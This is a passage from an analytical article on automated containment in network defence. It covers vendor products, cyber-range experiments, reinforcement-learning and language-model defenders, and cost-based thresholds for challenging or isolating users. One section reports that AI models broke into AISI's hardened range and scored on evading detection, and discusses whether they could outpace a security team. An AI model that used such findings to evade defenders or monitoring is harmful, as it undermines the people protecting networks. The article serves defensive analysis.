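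The researchers also ran pH on their own computers. Programs with narrow duties, such as the one that handles logins, settled within a day or two and then caused few anomalies. But small programs that displayed the time or the battery level made so many repetitive calls that pH soon treated their record as complete, then slowed them when the user moved a window. The program that controls the screen had the same problem, and delaying it could freeze the user's whole session. Large programs such as web browsers tended never to settle, so pH never delayed them.

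The delay was supposed to end by itself as normal calls pushed the anomalies out of the last 128, but it slowed those normal calls too. A program with four anomalies needed at least 80 seconds to recover, and one with ten would have needed more than an hour. A user whose clock had stopped therefore had to release it by hand, with a command that cleared the program's recent anomalies.

Somayaji and Forrest expected a two-hour delay to frustrate most intruders. To deal with patient intruders, they suggested killing any process delayed for more than about 30 minutes. Relying on impatience works poorly against an AI agent, because waiting puts little burden on its operator. Against such an attacker, a delay is useful mainly because it limits the damage while the defence gathers enough evidence for a more severe step.

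### How Microsoft's attack disruption chooses a step

Microsoft's Defender XDR collects alerts from an organisation's machines, accounts and other systems. Its *automatic attack disruption* feature can suspend accounts and cut off machines without human approval. The feature links related alerts into one incident and acts on the incident as a whole, with good reason. Shen and colleagues analysed test results from 37 security vendors and concluded that alerts about single steps of an attack do not provide enough confidence for a product to act (cited in Prinos and Brush, 2026, *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*).

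Microsoft claims that the system isolates a device only after a "high-confidence verdict", and says it keeps that threshold at 99% precision. Precision is the share of verdicts that are right, so about one isolation in a hundred would hit a healthy machine. The figure does not measure how many attacks the system misses, and Microsoft does not explain in its announcement how it calculated the figure.

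The available actions depend on what the attacker controls. Microsoft lists "disable user", which suspends a compromised account, and "device contain", which blocks communication with a suspicious device. Jeffrey Appel, who writes guides to Microsoft's security products, also lists containing a user or an IP address. Actions in other companies' systems, such as Okta and Amazon's cloud, are in preview, according to Microsoft's configuration guide.

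trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* distinguishes between containing a device and isolating it. Defender contains a device by telling the machines around it to refuse its traffic. This works even if the suspect machine does not run Defender, but it presumably leaves the attacker free to reach any neighbour that does not run it either. Isolation takes effect on the suspect machine itself and blocks all network traffic except Defender's own and that of any services the customer has exempted. Defender has been able to isolate machines automatically since a preview in May 2026.

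Automatic isolation covers only workstations that run Defender. This limits the disruption, because isolating a server could interrupt work for everyone who uses it. A security administrator can also exclude chosen accounts and other assets from automatic responses, but Microsoft advises against it because each exclusion weakens the protection. If an attacker takes over an excluded account, defenders have to respond manually, which is slower.

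An analyst can undo a restriction by selecting the contained user or device in the incident view and releasing it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. The system also releases an isolated machine automatically after a time limit.

Microsoft's example of the new action comes from QNET, a direct-selling company. A user there had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. After the first serious alerts, the system took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the machine, another 14 to start the procedure and 12 more to complete it, for a total of 128 seconds.

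This is a single case that the vendor chose, and the 128 seconds are counted from the alerts. Microsoft's timeline shows that the file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker's code may have been on the machine for up to 53 minutes before the first alert. Still, 128 seconds is far shorter than the average breakout time of 29 minutes, though longer than the fastest, which was 27 seconds.

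Containing one account or machine may not end an attack. In another case Microsoft describes, intruders used a compromised account to try to encrypt a company's machines over the network, about half an hour after their activity began. The attempt came from a computer that did not run Defender, but the system had already contained the account, so the protected machines refused the connection. Later that day the intruders tried again with other compromised accounts, and the system contained those too.

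Tests by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) point to the same limit. Its specialists attacked critical-infrastructure organisations with permission, and at one of them rapid containment stopped the initial intrusion. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the containment still left routes open to an attacker who obtained a trusted identity or another foothold inside.

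### Blackpoint, Darktrace and CrowdStrike

Blackpoint Cyber, which monitors other companies' systems, sells an agent that contains suspected takeovers of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* reports that the agent acts on its own only on "high-confidence threats". Blackpoint trained it on years of its analysts' decisions, evidence from hundreds of breaches and data from nearly a million accounts.

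The company claims that the agent contains attacks in less than two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best. The launch announcement does not specify when timing starts, what evidence counts as high confidence, which accounts a customer can exclude or how someone wrongly locked out gets back in. A buyer would need those answers to judge the speed, because an agent could reach 21 seconds by acting on weaker evidence.

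Darktrace, a British company, offers a middle step that the others lack. Its autonomous response compares a device's connections with the device's usual pattern and can block only the unusual ones for a set period, so a suspect laptop can still reach the printer and the mail server. Like pH, it defines normal behaviour from the device's own history, so a new but legitimate task looks abnormal. Customers can also require a person to confirm each action.

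CrowdStrike's endpoint product can cut a machine off from everything except CrowdStrike's service. Its newer agentic response uses language models to investigate an alert before a containment step, within limits the customer sets. Such an agent can weigh evidence that no fixed rule covers, but its response to a given alert is harder to predict.

### What outsiders have tested

There is little independent evidence on these products. Prinos and Brush come closest to testing Microsoft's system, though their aim was to measure how well language models could choose Defender's settings. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, a program that automatically attacks a customer's network to find weaknesses. They ran NodeZero against a laboratory network of eight machines protected by Defender.

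In early trials, Defender automatically contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal credentials and move between machines, so several runs in a row produced almost no data. This is better evidence than a vendor's case study because the testers wanted the attack to proceed. But alerts from earlier runs had accumulated and left the machines with a high risk rating, so Defender might have acted later on a network with no recent alerts.

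The trials could not show why Defender acted when it did. Prinos and Brush note that customers can set the level of automation and exclude accounts, but cannot see how the classifier decides to contain a user. They also found that Defender's automatic behaviour varied during the evaluation, which makes test results hard to reproduce.

MITRE, a US non-profit, tests commercial products against imitations of known attackers, but does not publish the settings that vendors change to improve their scores. Prinos and Brush also cite Karantzas and Patsakis's assessment of eleven products, most of which neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks. Nobody appears to have tested Blackpoint's speed or accuracy independently.

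### An invented intrusion, minute by minute

This example is invented, including its thresholds and times. An attacker has sent a bookkeeper at an engineering firm to a fake login page. The firm's defence scores each session from 0 to 100 and can act on her sessions, her account and her laptop.

| Time | What happens | Restriction | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The attacker relays her password and a texted code from the fake page. | Login challenge, because his network is new | He passes it |
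| 09:02 | His session downloads 300 invoices in a minute. She usually opens about 20 in an hour. | Ten files a minute | After 15 minutes of normal activity, or when the session passes a passkey challenge |
| 09:04 | He opens a folder of suppliers' bank details that she is allowed to read but never has. | Read-only access without that folder | When the session passes a passkey challenge |
| 09:06 | He ignores the challenge and tries to register his own phone as a login method. | Revocation of all her sessions | When she signs in with her passkey |
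| 09:08 | He tries her password again from a different network. | Password reset | When she proves her identity with the passkey and sets a new password |
| 09:12 | Malware that she downloaded from the fake page starts copying stored passwords on her laptop. | Isolation of the laptop and suspension of her account, by 09:14 | Isolation after four hours if a scan is clean, suspension when the help desk has checked her identity |
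| 09:15 | Logs show that the laptop tried to reach three other machines before its isolation. | Slower logins between machines in that part of the network | After 30 minutes without another attempt |

The defence never reaches the last step, which is to shut down a network segment. The firm allows this only if the malware appears on five machines, because a shutdown would also stop the workshop's equipment. The later steps cannot recover the more than 300 invoices that the attacker took before the first limit applied or while it allowed him ten files a minute.

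If there had been no attacker and the bookkeeper had been collecting invoices for an audit, the rate limit would still have slowed her at 09:02. She would have used her passkey by touching a fingerprint sensor once, and the download would have resumed within seconds. The same rule prevents an attacker from taking most of the files he would otherwise get.

The firm's first restrictions apply to a session, and only later ones apply to the account. At 09:07, the bookkeeper notices that she is signed out and signs in again with her passkey. This should restore only the session that passed the challenge. If it cleared the whole account, the attacker's next attempt with her password would come just after the defence had stopped treating the account as suspicious.

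Passing a login challenge is good evidence that the user is present, so it can justify lifting a rate limit. But it doesn't show that her laptop is clean, so the laptop should stay isolated until a scan finds nothing, no matter how many challenges she passes.

### The way back down

A *reversible action* is a restriction that staff can undo within a stated time by a rehearsed procedure. In the invented case, the help desk checks the bookkeeper's identity at 10:00 and lends her another laptop, on which she sets a new password. Her account is read-only at first and regains its other permissions an hour later if nothing unusual happens. She loses an hour of ordinary work, but the read-only stage prevents the attacker from making payments to himself if the help desk has mistakenly let him in.

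At 13:14 the four hours of isolation run out. The scan still finds the malware, so the timer starts again and a technician erases the laptop. If the isolation had ended on the timer alone, the malware could have reconnected to its operator. Microsoft says its automatic release is meant to prevent prolonged disruption to the business. That is a sensible aim for a false alarm, but releasing an infected machine is safe only if somebody has cleaned it first.

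Restrictions can also *flap*, or switch on and off repeatedly, when a score hovers around a threshold. Suppose the firm slows any session that scores 50 or more and releases it as soon as the score falls below 50. A session that scores 48, 52, 49 and 53 in successive minutes would be free, slowed, free and slowed again. The user could not work reliably, and the help desk could not reproduce the problem.

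The usual remedy is to set a lower threshold for release than for restriction, which engineers call *hysteresis*. The firm might impose the limit at 50 but lift it only after the score has stayed below 30 for ten minutes. However, a user whose score settles at 35 remains slowed, even though 35 would never have triggered the limit. The firm can let her remove the limit at any time by passing a challenge.

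A patient attacker can exploit fixed waiting periods by behaving normally for ten minutes, taking a few more files and stopping again. To counter this, the defence can keep a record of recent restrictions, so that a second one on the same day lasts longer or starts one step higher. After a third, the firm might require an analyst to approve lifting the restriction.

Letting old alerts count for too long is also harmful, as Prinos and Brush found when alerts from earlier tests caused Defender to stop later ones. They solved the problem by closing the alerts, ending the isolation and resetting the machines' risk scores after every run. Software handled these steps, but someone had to release the contained users by hand in Microsoft's portal. In a company where nobody closes old alerts, one small anomaly could be enough to isolate a machine weeks later. If a mistake contained hundreds of accounts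 at once, releasing them by hand would take far longer than containing them did.

### AI attackers against defended networks

The best-known tests of AI attackers have not included defenders who respond. In April 2026, after testing Claude Mythos Preview on an undefended network, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would build ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. A month later it still warned that its results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports.

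AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest range so far, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

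Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre and no incident response by people or AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Nothing in the range would have revoked a session, suspended an account or isolated a machine as evidence accumulated. AISI had also switched off the AI models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and a misconfigured router gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

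GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours. A defence that noticed the intrusion an hour after it began would have had time for every step from slowing the account to isolating the machine. The test cannot show whether a defence would have noticed, or whether a model that expected a response would have moved faster or more quietly.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI itself said a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" such a team.

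Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that the models' ability to avoid detection has grown more slowly than their ability to attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If that gap holds outside the laboratory, defences that respond to suspicious behaviour should still get a chance to act. However, these were short, separate exercises, and an attacker needs to avoid detection throughout an intrusion.

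To measure a response's effect, researchers have to run the same attacker with and without it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, describes such an experiment. An unscripted language-model agent tries to break into a network and steal data, first in a range that changes only in response to the agent's actions and then in one where defending agents also make changes. According to Prinos and Brush, the defenders use open-source security tools, so the experiment does not test the automatic containment in commercial products.

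*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest published comparison of automated containment. The experiment used a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated employees who generated ordinary activity. The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that combines machine learning with fixed rules and is not a language model. It attacked the network for two hours, about the time it needed to reach its goals unopposed.

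The defenders could either switch a machine off or block traffic between it and the other parts of the network. The researchers penalised them for machines that Lore reached and for the disruption that their own actions caused. They compared one defence that followed hand-written rules, several that learned by trial and error in a simulator (*reinforcement learning*), and five people with experience of reading security logs.

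The hand-written defence blocked Lore well, but it acted on every alert, which disrupted much legitimate work. One of the trained defences consistently had a lower total cost and also kept Lore from completing its attack. The five people had the lowest costs because they were better at recognising false alarms. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the trained defences have potential but need much more work before anyone could use them in practice.

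People may have had that advantage partly because the defenders had so few options. The defenders could only shut down or block a machine, so every false alarm they acted on took a whole machine out of use. Slowing a suspicious machine or asking its user for proof of identity would have made the same mistake less disruptive, although nobody has yet tested this on a network of this size.

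## Where to set the thresholds

The hand-written defence in Nyberg and colleagues' experiment acted on every alert. To avoid this, a defence needs a threshold for each restriction, a level of suspicion below which the restriction does more harm than good. The right threshold depends on how common attacks are, how much harm each kind of mistake does and how well the restriction works. A company can calculate it by estimating all three. The following example uses an invented company and invented numbers.

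### Most flagged sessions are innocent

The company's service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, and attackers have hijacked 100 of them. Its detector catches 99% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the legitimate ones. But 0.1% of nearly a million is about 1,000, so each day the detector flags 99 attackers and about 1,000 legitimate users. The probability that a flagged session is hostile is

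$$\frac{99}{99 + 1{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

If the company blocked every flagged session, ten of every eleven people it blocked would be innocent.

Catching more attackers would barely change this probability. Finding all 100 would raise it to 9.1%, while halving the false positives would raise it to 16.5%. The number of attacks matters just as much. With ten hijacked sessions a day, about 1% of the original detector's flags would be correct, and with 1,000, half would be. A detector can therefore do very well on a test set in which half the sessions are attacks and still be wrong about most of the people it flags in use.

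### Deriving the thresholds from costs

Suppose a successful attack costs the company 100,000. A login challenge costs an innocent user 5 in lost time and stops 90% of attackers. Isolation stops all of them but costs 2,000 if the user is innocent. If *p* is the probability that a session is hostile, the expected cost of each choice is:

- Do nothing: 100,000*p*
- Challenge: 5(1 − *p*) + 10,000*p*, because one attacker in ten gets through
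- Isolate: 2,000(1 − *p*)

Challenging is cheaper than doing nothing once *p* exceeds about 0.006%, and isolating is cheaper than challenging once *p* exceeds about 16.6%. The company should therefore challenge a flagged session, for which *p* is 9%. Doing nothing would cost 9,000 on average, isolating 1,820 and challenging 905.

If the company could not issue challenges, it could only isolate a session or leave it alone. Isolation would then be worthwhile above about 2%, so the company would isolate all 1,100 flagged sessions every day and lose about 2 million in interrupted work. Challenging them costs about 1 million, nearly all of it from the ten or so attackers who pass. The option to challenge raises the threshold for isolation because challenges already stop most attackers at very little cost.

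Across the whole service, 0.01% of sessions are hostile. This is above the lower threshold of 0.006%, so without a detector the company should challenge everyone. The detector is useful mainly because it shows which users the company can leave alone. Only one of the roughly 999,000 sessions it does not flag is hostile.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Challenge above | Isolate above |
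|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.006% | 16.6% |
| An attack costs 10,000 | 0.06% | 67% |
| An attack costs 1,000,000 | 0.0006% | 2% |
| The challenge stops 50% of attackers | 0.01% | 3.8% |
| The challenge stops 99% of attackers | 0.005% | 67% |
| The challenge costs an innocent user 50 | 0.06% | 16.3% |
| Isolation costs 20,000, as it might for a shared server | 0.006% | 67% |

A stronger challenge greatly raises the threshold for isolating a session. If attackers can relay text codes through a fake page and the challenge stops only half of them, the company should isolate a flagged session immediately, since the 9% chance of an attack is well above the 3.8% threshold. If it switches to passkeys that stop 99% of attackers, it should isolate only when an attack is more likely than not.

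These thresholds are far below the 99% precision that Microsoft claims for its automatic isolation. In this example, a company that refused to isolate below 99% would be acting as if a mistaken isolation cost 990,000. Microsoft's figure is an average over all its verdicts, so the least certain ones may be right much less than 99% of the time. A vendor also has reasons to be stricter than its customers. It does not know what an hour without a given laptop costs each of them, and they are more likely to blame it for an outage it caused than for an attack it missed.

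The cost of an attack is usually the hardest number to estimate, because most intrusions cost little and a few are ruinous. A company that doesn't estimate it still has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed attack and the harm of disrupting legitimate activity.

### A failed challenge as evidence

When someone fails a challenge, the company has to decide whether to offer another one or isolate the machine. That person may be an attacker who still has the stolen password and can try again, or an owner who left her phone at home.

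Suppose that 90% of attackers fail and 20% of legitimate users do. Each day, about 89 attackers and 200 legitimate users fail, so the probability that a failed session is hostile is 89/289, or about 31%. The same result comes from multiplying the odds before the challenge by the ratio of the two failure rates:

$$\frac{99}{1{,}000} \times \frac{0.90}{0.20} \approx 0.45, \qquad \frac{0.45}{1 + 0.45} \approx 31\%$$

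This is above the 16.6% threshold, so the company should isolate the machines. Isolating all 289 would cost about 400,000 in interrupted work, whereas a second challenge as good as the first would let about nine attackers through, at a cost of about 890,000.

Now suppose that 52% of legitimate users fail, which is the share of challenged sign-ins at Google that did not succeed in the same session. The 89 attackers are then among 609 people who failed, and the probability that any one of them is an attacker is only about 14.6%. Isolating all 609 would cost more than 1 million, so a second challenge is the better choice. The better choice changes from isolation to a second challenge when about 45% of legitimate users fail. Isolating after one failed challenge could therefore be a good rule for employees who carry security keys but a bad one for customers who rarely see a challenge.

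The calculation assumes that the second challenge is independent of the first, which is unlikely. An attacker who failed because he does not have the victim's phone will probably fail again. If a second challenge stopped 97% of the attackers who had failed the first, the threshold for isolation would rise to 40%, so 31% would no longer be enough. But an owner without her phone will fail again too, and the harm to her from a day without her account is much greater than 5.

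Passing a challenge is also evidence, and it lowers the probability from 9% to about 1.2%. That is still far above the 0.006% threshold, so the formula would have the company challenge the same person again immediately. This would be a mistake, because an attacker who relayed the first code can relay the second, and repeated challenges wear legitimate users down. The company should give each repeated challenge a higher penalty in the formula than the last, and ask for a different kind of proof if it still has doubts.

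### The price of waiting for approval

The company could ask a person to confirm each isolation. Suppose the reviewer recognises every real attack and catches 90% of false alarms, and that an attack's cost of 100,000 builds up evenly over an hour. For a session that is 31% likely to be hostile, the review saves an average of 0.69 × 0.9 × 2,000, or about 1,240, by preventing mistaken isolations. Each minute of waiting costs an average of 0.31 × 100,000/60, or about 517, so the review is worthwhile only if the reviewer answers within about 2.4 minutes.

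In general, the longest wait that pays is

$$t = T \times \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{rC}{L}$$

where *T* is the time over which the loss builds up, *r* is the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches, *C* is the cost of a mistaken isolation and *L* is the cost of an attack. The next table shows how the deadline changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|
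| As stated | 2.4 minutes |
| The session is 20% likely to be hostile | 4.3 minutes |
| The session is 60% likely to be hostile | 43 seconds |
| The loss builds up over eight hours | 19 minutes |
| The loss builds up over five minutes | 12 seconds |
| An attack costs 200,000 | 1.2 minutes |
| A mistaken isolation costs 4,000 | 4.8 minutes |
| The reviewer catches 50% of false alarms | 1.3 minutes |
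| The reviewer also clears 2% of real attacks | 1.2 minutes |
| The reviewer also clears 5% of real attacks | Waiting never pays |

The last row shows the most serious problem with human approval. A reviewer who lets through about one real attack in 25 cancels the whole benefit of review, even if she answers instantly, because each missed attack does fifty times as much harm as a mistaken isolation.

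The deadline also includes the time an alert spends in the queue. With 289 failed challenges a day, the reviewer would receive an average of one every five minutes around the clock. When several came at once, the deadline for most would pass before she opened them.

Real losses do not build up evenly either. A thief who copies a database may do most of the damage in the first few minutes, while ransomware may do almost none until it starts encrypting files. Waiting therefore does much less harm with ransomware, until encryption starts, but a defence can use that time only if it can distinguish the two kinds of attack.

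The same reviewer can be more useful after an isolation than before it. If she releases innocent users quickly enough to halve the average cost of a mistake, from 2,000 to 1,000, the threshold for isolation drops from 16.6% to about 9%. The company could then isolate on weaker evidence because the average mistake would disrupt less legitimate work.

### When evidence arrives continuously

The calculations so far treat each decision separately, but during an intrusion new alerts keep arriving, and a defender who acts now has fewer options later. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models this using *optimal stopping*, the mathematics of choosing when to take an action that can be taken only a limited number of times.

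Their defender protects a network with a public gateway that customers use and an attacker may enter through. Time advances in steps of 30 seconds. The network has three states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, or the end of the episode. An intrusion has a 1% chance of beginning at any given step. The defender cannot observe the state directly. At each step it sees the number of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, and how many defensive actions it has left.

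It then chooses between "continue" and "stop". Each "stop" triggers the next restriction in a fixed order. The first revokes all user certificates, which recovers compromised accounts. The second blocks network addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged. The third blocks all incoming traffic at the gateway, which ends the attack but also cuts off service to customers.

The defender earns 1 point for each step in which it keeps the service running. For each step under attack, it loses 10 points divided by the total number of stops the attack requires. It earns a reward for each stop it makes during an intrusion, and the reward is largest for the final stop. If it makes a stop at any other time, it gives up the point for service.

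The defender uses the alerts to keep a running estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way, which Hammar and Stadler call its *belief*. Suppose the belief is 5%. The chance that an intrusion began in the latest step raises it to about 6%. If the new alerts are six times as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation, the belief rises to about 27%. The defender repeats this calculation, which uses the same arithmetic as for the failed challenge, every 30 seconds.

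Hammar and Stadler prove that the best strategy needs only one threshold on this belief for each remaining stop. With *l* stops left, the defender should stop when

$$b \geq \alpha_l, \qquad \text{where } \alpha_1 \geq \alpha_2 \geq \dots \geq \alpha_L$$

Here *b* is the belief and *L* is the total number of stops. Each restriction's threshold is at least as high as the one before. The final stop earns the largest reward if there is an attack, but it gives up all future reward for keeping the service running, so it requires more certainty. The earlier stops leave the service and the remaining options in place.

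The proof for several stops needs one condition, roughly that more alerts always point more strongly towards an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler judged this reasonable after measuring 21,000 steps on an emulated network of 31 components. The condition could fail against an attacker who disables the logging, because a lack of alerts would then be the suspicious sign.

The theorem shows that the thresholds exist but does not give their values. The researchers found them by trial and error in a simulator. Their algorithm shifts all the thresholds slightly in a random direction, runs one simulated episode with the shifted values and another with the opposite shift, and moves the thresholds towards whichever values did better. It repeated this over 10,000 training episodes for each of three attackers. One stop defeats the novice, who guesses passwords and scans noisily. Defeating the experienced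 attacker takes two stops. Only closing the gateway defeats the expert, who avoids guessing passwords.

The learned thresholds prevented nearly every intrusion and rarely triggered a stop before one had begun. They scored close to an ideal defender that knew exactly when the attack started, and far better than a rule that acted on every alert or the open-source tool Snort with its recommended settings. They beat a standard method that uses a single threshold of 0.75 for every stop, which supports having a separate threshold for each restriction. Results were slightly worse on the emulated network, where each evaluation covered only five episodes, than in the simulator.

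The two skilled attackers were harder to defend against because their alerts mostly overlapped with those of normal operation, which made the defender more likely to stop too early. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their attackers follow a fixed script and that the defender learns only when to act, since the order of restrictions is given. They also trained a separate defender for each attacker and gave it the number of stops that attacker required, which a real defender would not know. The model has no way to lift a restriction, so it can't be used to set the threshold for lifting one.

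### How the CAGE challenges price disruption

Larger simulations let a defender choose among many actions and learn the consequences. The best-known are the CAGE challenges, public competitions run since 2021 by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Most entrants train their defenders by reinforcement learning against a scripted attacker. In the first challenge, a defender lost 10 points for every step in which an operational server was compromised. The winning entry, described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lost fewer than 10 points on average over an entire episode.

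The fourth challenge, held in 2024, models disruption in more detail. Five defending agents share a fictional military network with simulated users, who work, connect to services and occasionally open phishing emails. About 1% of the users' ordinary actions set off a false alert. The defenders can investigate a machine, set up decoys, remove malicious processes, block traffic between zones or restore a machine to a clean state. Restoring a machine takes five steps, and its user cannot work during that time.

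TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* page lists penalties that depend on the zone and the active mission. Some are shown here in points lost.

| Zone and phase | User cannot work | User cannot reach a service | User reaches a compromised service, or attacker disrupts a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, any phase | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Restricted Zone A, before its mission | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Restricted Zone A, during its mission | 2 | 1 | 3 |
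| Operational Zone A, before its mission | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operational Zone A, during its mission | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The same restriction on the same evidence can therefore be right in one zone and wrong in another. At headquarters, the penalty for an attacker's disruption is three times the penalty for a user's failed task. In the operational zone during its mission, the two penalties are equal, and restoring a single machine could incur a penalty of up to 50 points if its user tried to work at every step. Companies have similar periods, such as the day the payroll runs, but a fixed threshold does not adjust for them.

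Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore a defender requests, which the challenge's tables do not list. They studied KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two trained defenders that other researchers use as reference points. KEEP requested 77 Restores per episode and H-MARL 37. These deductions made up 41% of KEEP's total loss and 27% of H-MARL's, and they account for 40 of the roughly 51 points by which H-MARL leads. Researchers reading the scores would overestimate how much better H-MARL defends a network, because most of its lead comes from requesting fewer Restores.

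### What the trained defenders learned

KEEP learned to restore machines on fairly weak evidence. Rice and colleagues report that only 45.6% of its Restores were correct by its developers' own criterion. This may be reasonable, because a Restore outside the active mission zones lowers the score only slightly. A defender that maximises its score should therefore accept many false alarms, just as the invented company should isolate at 17%. Moving such a defender to a real network, where restoring a machine loses someone a day's work, would be dangerous because the old scoring is built into its behaviour and nobody can adjust it like a threshold.

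The learned behaviour is also specific to one attacker. Rice and colleagues changed the scripted attacker so that it gained full control of machines faster and spent more of its time causing damage. Both defenders lost about six times as many points as before.

Training is also unpredictable. The researchers repaired faults in KEEP's published training program, retrained KEEP from scratch, and continued three of the runs to 2,000 updates. Those three runs averaged −190, −219 and −317 points, compared with −191 for the released version. A single trained defender's score varies too, because it chooses its actions partly at random. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points, more than the gap between the top two entries on the leaderboard. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response strategy came from this kind of training.

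They also tested letting a supervisor override a trained defender. The supervisor was a simple program that knew which machines the attacker held and ordered Restores. The simulator silently discards any order that reaches an agent still busy with its previous action, so only 60% of the orders to KEEP and 36% of those to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited until the agent was free, scores against the more damaging attacker improved by 173 and 316 points per episode. A human reviewer's deadline may likewise depend on whether the defence can still carry out the decision when it arrives.

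The scores assigned to actions and outcomes may themselves be part of the problem. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) argue that detailed scoring systems draw arbitrary equivalences between the two. They compared these systems with much simpler ones on two simulators. One simple reward gave a point for each step in which the attacker held no machine. Another also deducted a point when the attacker held every machine.

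On networks of 2 to 50 machines, the second of these produced the best defenders on average, followed by the first. Both beat the detailed scoring and gave more consistent training. The defenders also used costly actions sparingly, although the simple reward did not penalise them. A reward that only deducted a point when the attacker held every machine was also simple, but it gave the worst results.

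This is encouraging for anyone who cannot estimate how much harm a Restore does. But the defenders' restraint may come from the simulator, where restoring a healthy machine wastes a turn that the defender needs elsewhere. A real defence can isolate a thousand laptops at once, so it does not have this constraint, and someone still has to estimate the harm from the disruption.

### Language models as responders

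Researchers can use a language model as the defender without training it in the simulator. They can describe the network and the available actions in words, and the model outputs a reason for each choice. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes such a defender in the fourth CAGE challenge, under the same penalties for interrupting users' work.

Reading the model's stated reasons exposed a weakness that a score would have hidden. The developers had removed the option to do nothing so that the model would stay active. They grouped 499 of its decisions from one episode by the reasons given. In one group of 101, the model ordered an investigation even though its stated reasons included that it was still setting up a decoy. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards such orders, so up to a fifth of these decisions had no effect.

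The wasted orders were harmless there, but on a real network a responder that must act at every step will eventually restrict someone without good reason. In the invented company, doing nothing is the right choice for more than 99.8% of sessions.

US defence funding now supports work on teams of such models, including *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026). Whatever their design, they have the same problem as the detector described at the start. A stated confidence of 90% is a usable threshold only if about 90% of the sessions given that score are hostile, and someone has to check this on traffic where attacks are as rare as they are in practice.

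### Payments: a threshold set by law

European payment rules tie the threshold to measured results. They normally require *strong customer authentication*, meaning at least two factors, for an online payment. Rules that took effect on 14 September 2019 let a bank or other payment provider skip it for a payment that looks low-risk, provided that the provider's fraud rate is low enough. The larger the payment, the lower the rate has to be. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets these maximum rates:

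| Payment up to | Online card payments | Online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider must also analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as abnormal spending. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% could therefore skip the extra check on an ordinary €200 purchase but not on a €400 one.

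Multiplying each limit by its rate gives a rough estimate of the loss allowed under the rules. The result is 13, 15 and 5 cents for the largest card payment in each band, and at most 2.5 cents for transfers. This explanation of the rates does not appear in the rules, but the pattern resembles the company's lower threshold, below which an attack is too unlikely to justify troubling the customer.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) says providers must calculate the rate by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of the same type over a rolling 90 days. In a separate answer, the EBA says each provider uses only its own rate, so a customer's bank does not need to know how much fraud the shop's provider suffers.

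The EBA has confirmed that the calculation includes payments both with and without strong authentication. This keeps a provider from reporting only its safest payments, but it also lets low fraud on well-protected payments offset high fraud on the rest. Suppose a provider skips strong authentication on a tenth of its card payments by value and loses 0.5% of that value to fraud, while it loses 0.05% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.095%, so it still qualifies for the €100 limit, although the fraud rate on the payments without strong authentication is nearly four times the permitted rate.

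The rates in the table were adopted in 2017. In 2023, the Commission proposed replacing the underlying payment law, so a provider should check the current text before relying on these rates.

This approach depends on finding out about mistakes. Customers usually notice missing money and complain, so a provider that sets its threshold too loosely will see its fraud rate rise and lose the exemption. A company defending its network gets much weaker feedback. Employees complain about wrongful lockouts within minutes, but nobody may ever report an intruder the defence let through, so most pressure to change the thresholds will be to raise them.

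## How automatic restrictions fail, by mistake and by provocation

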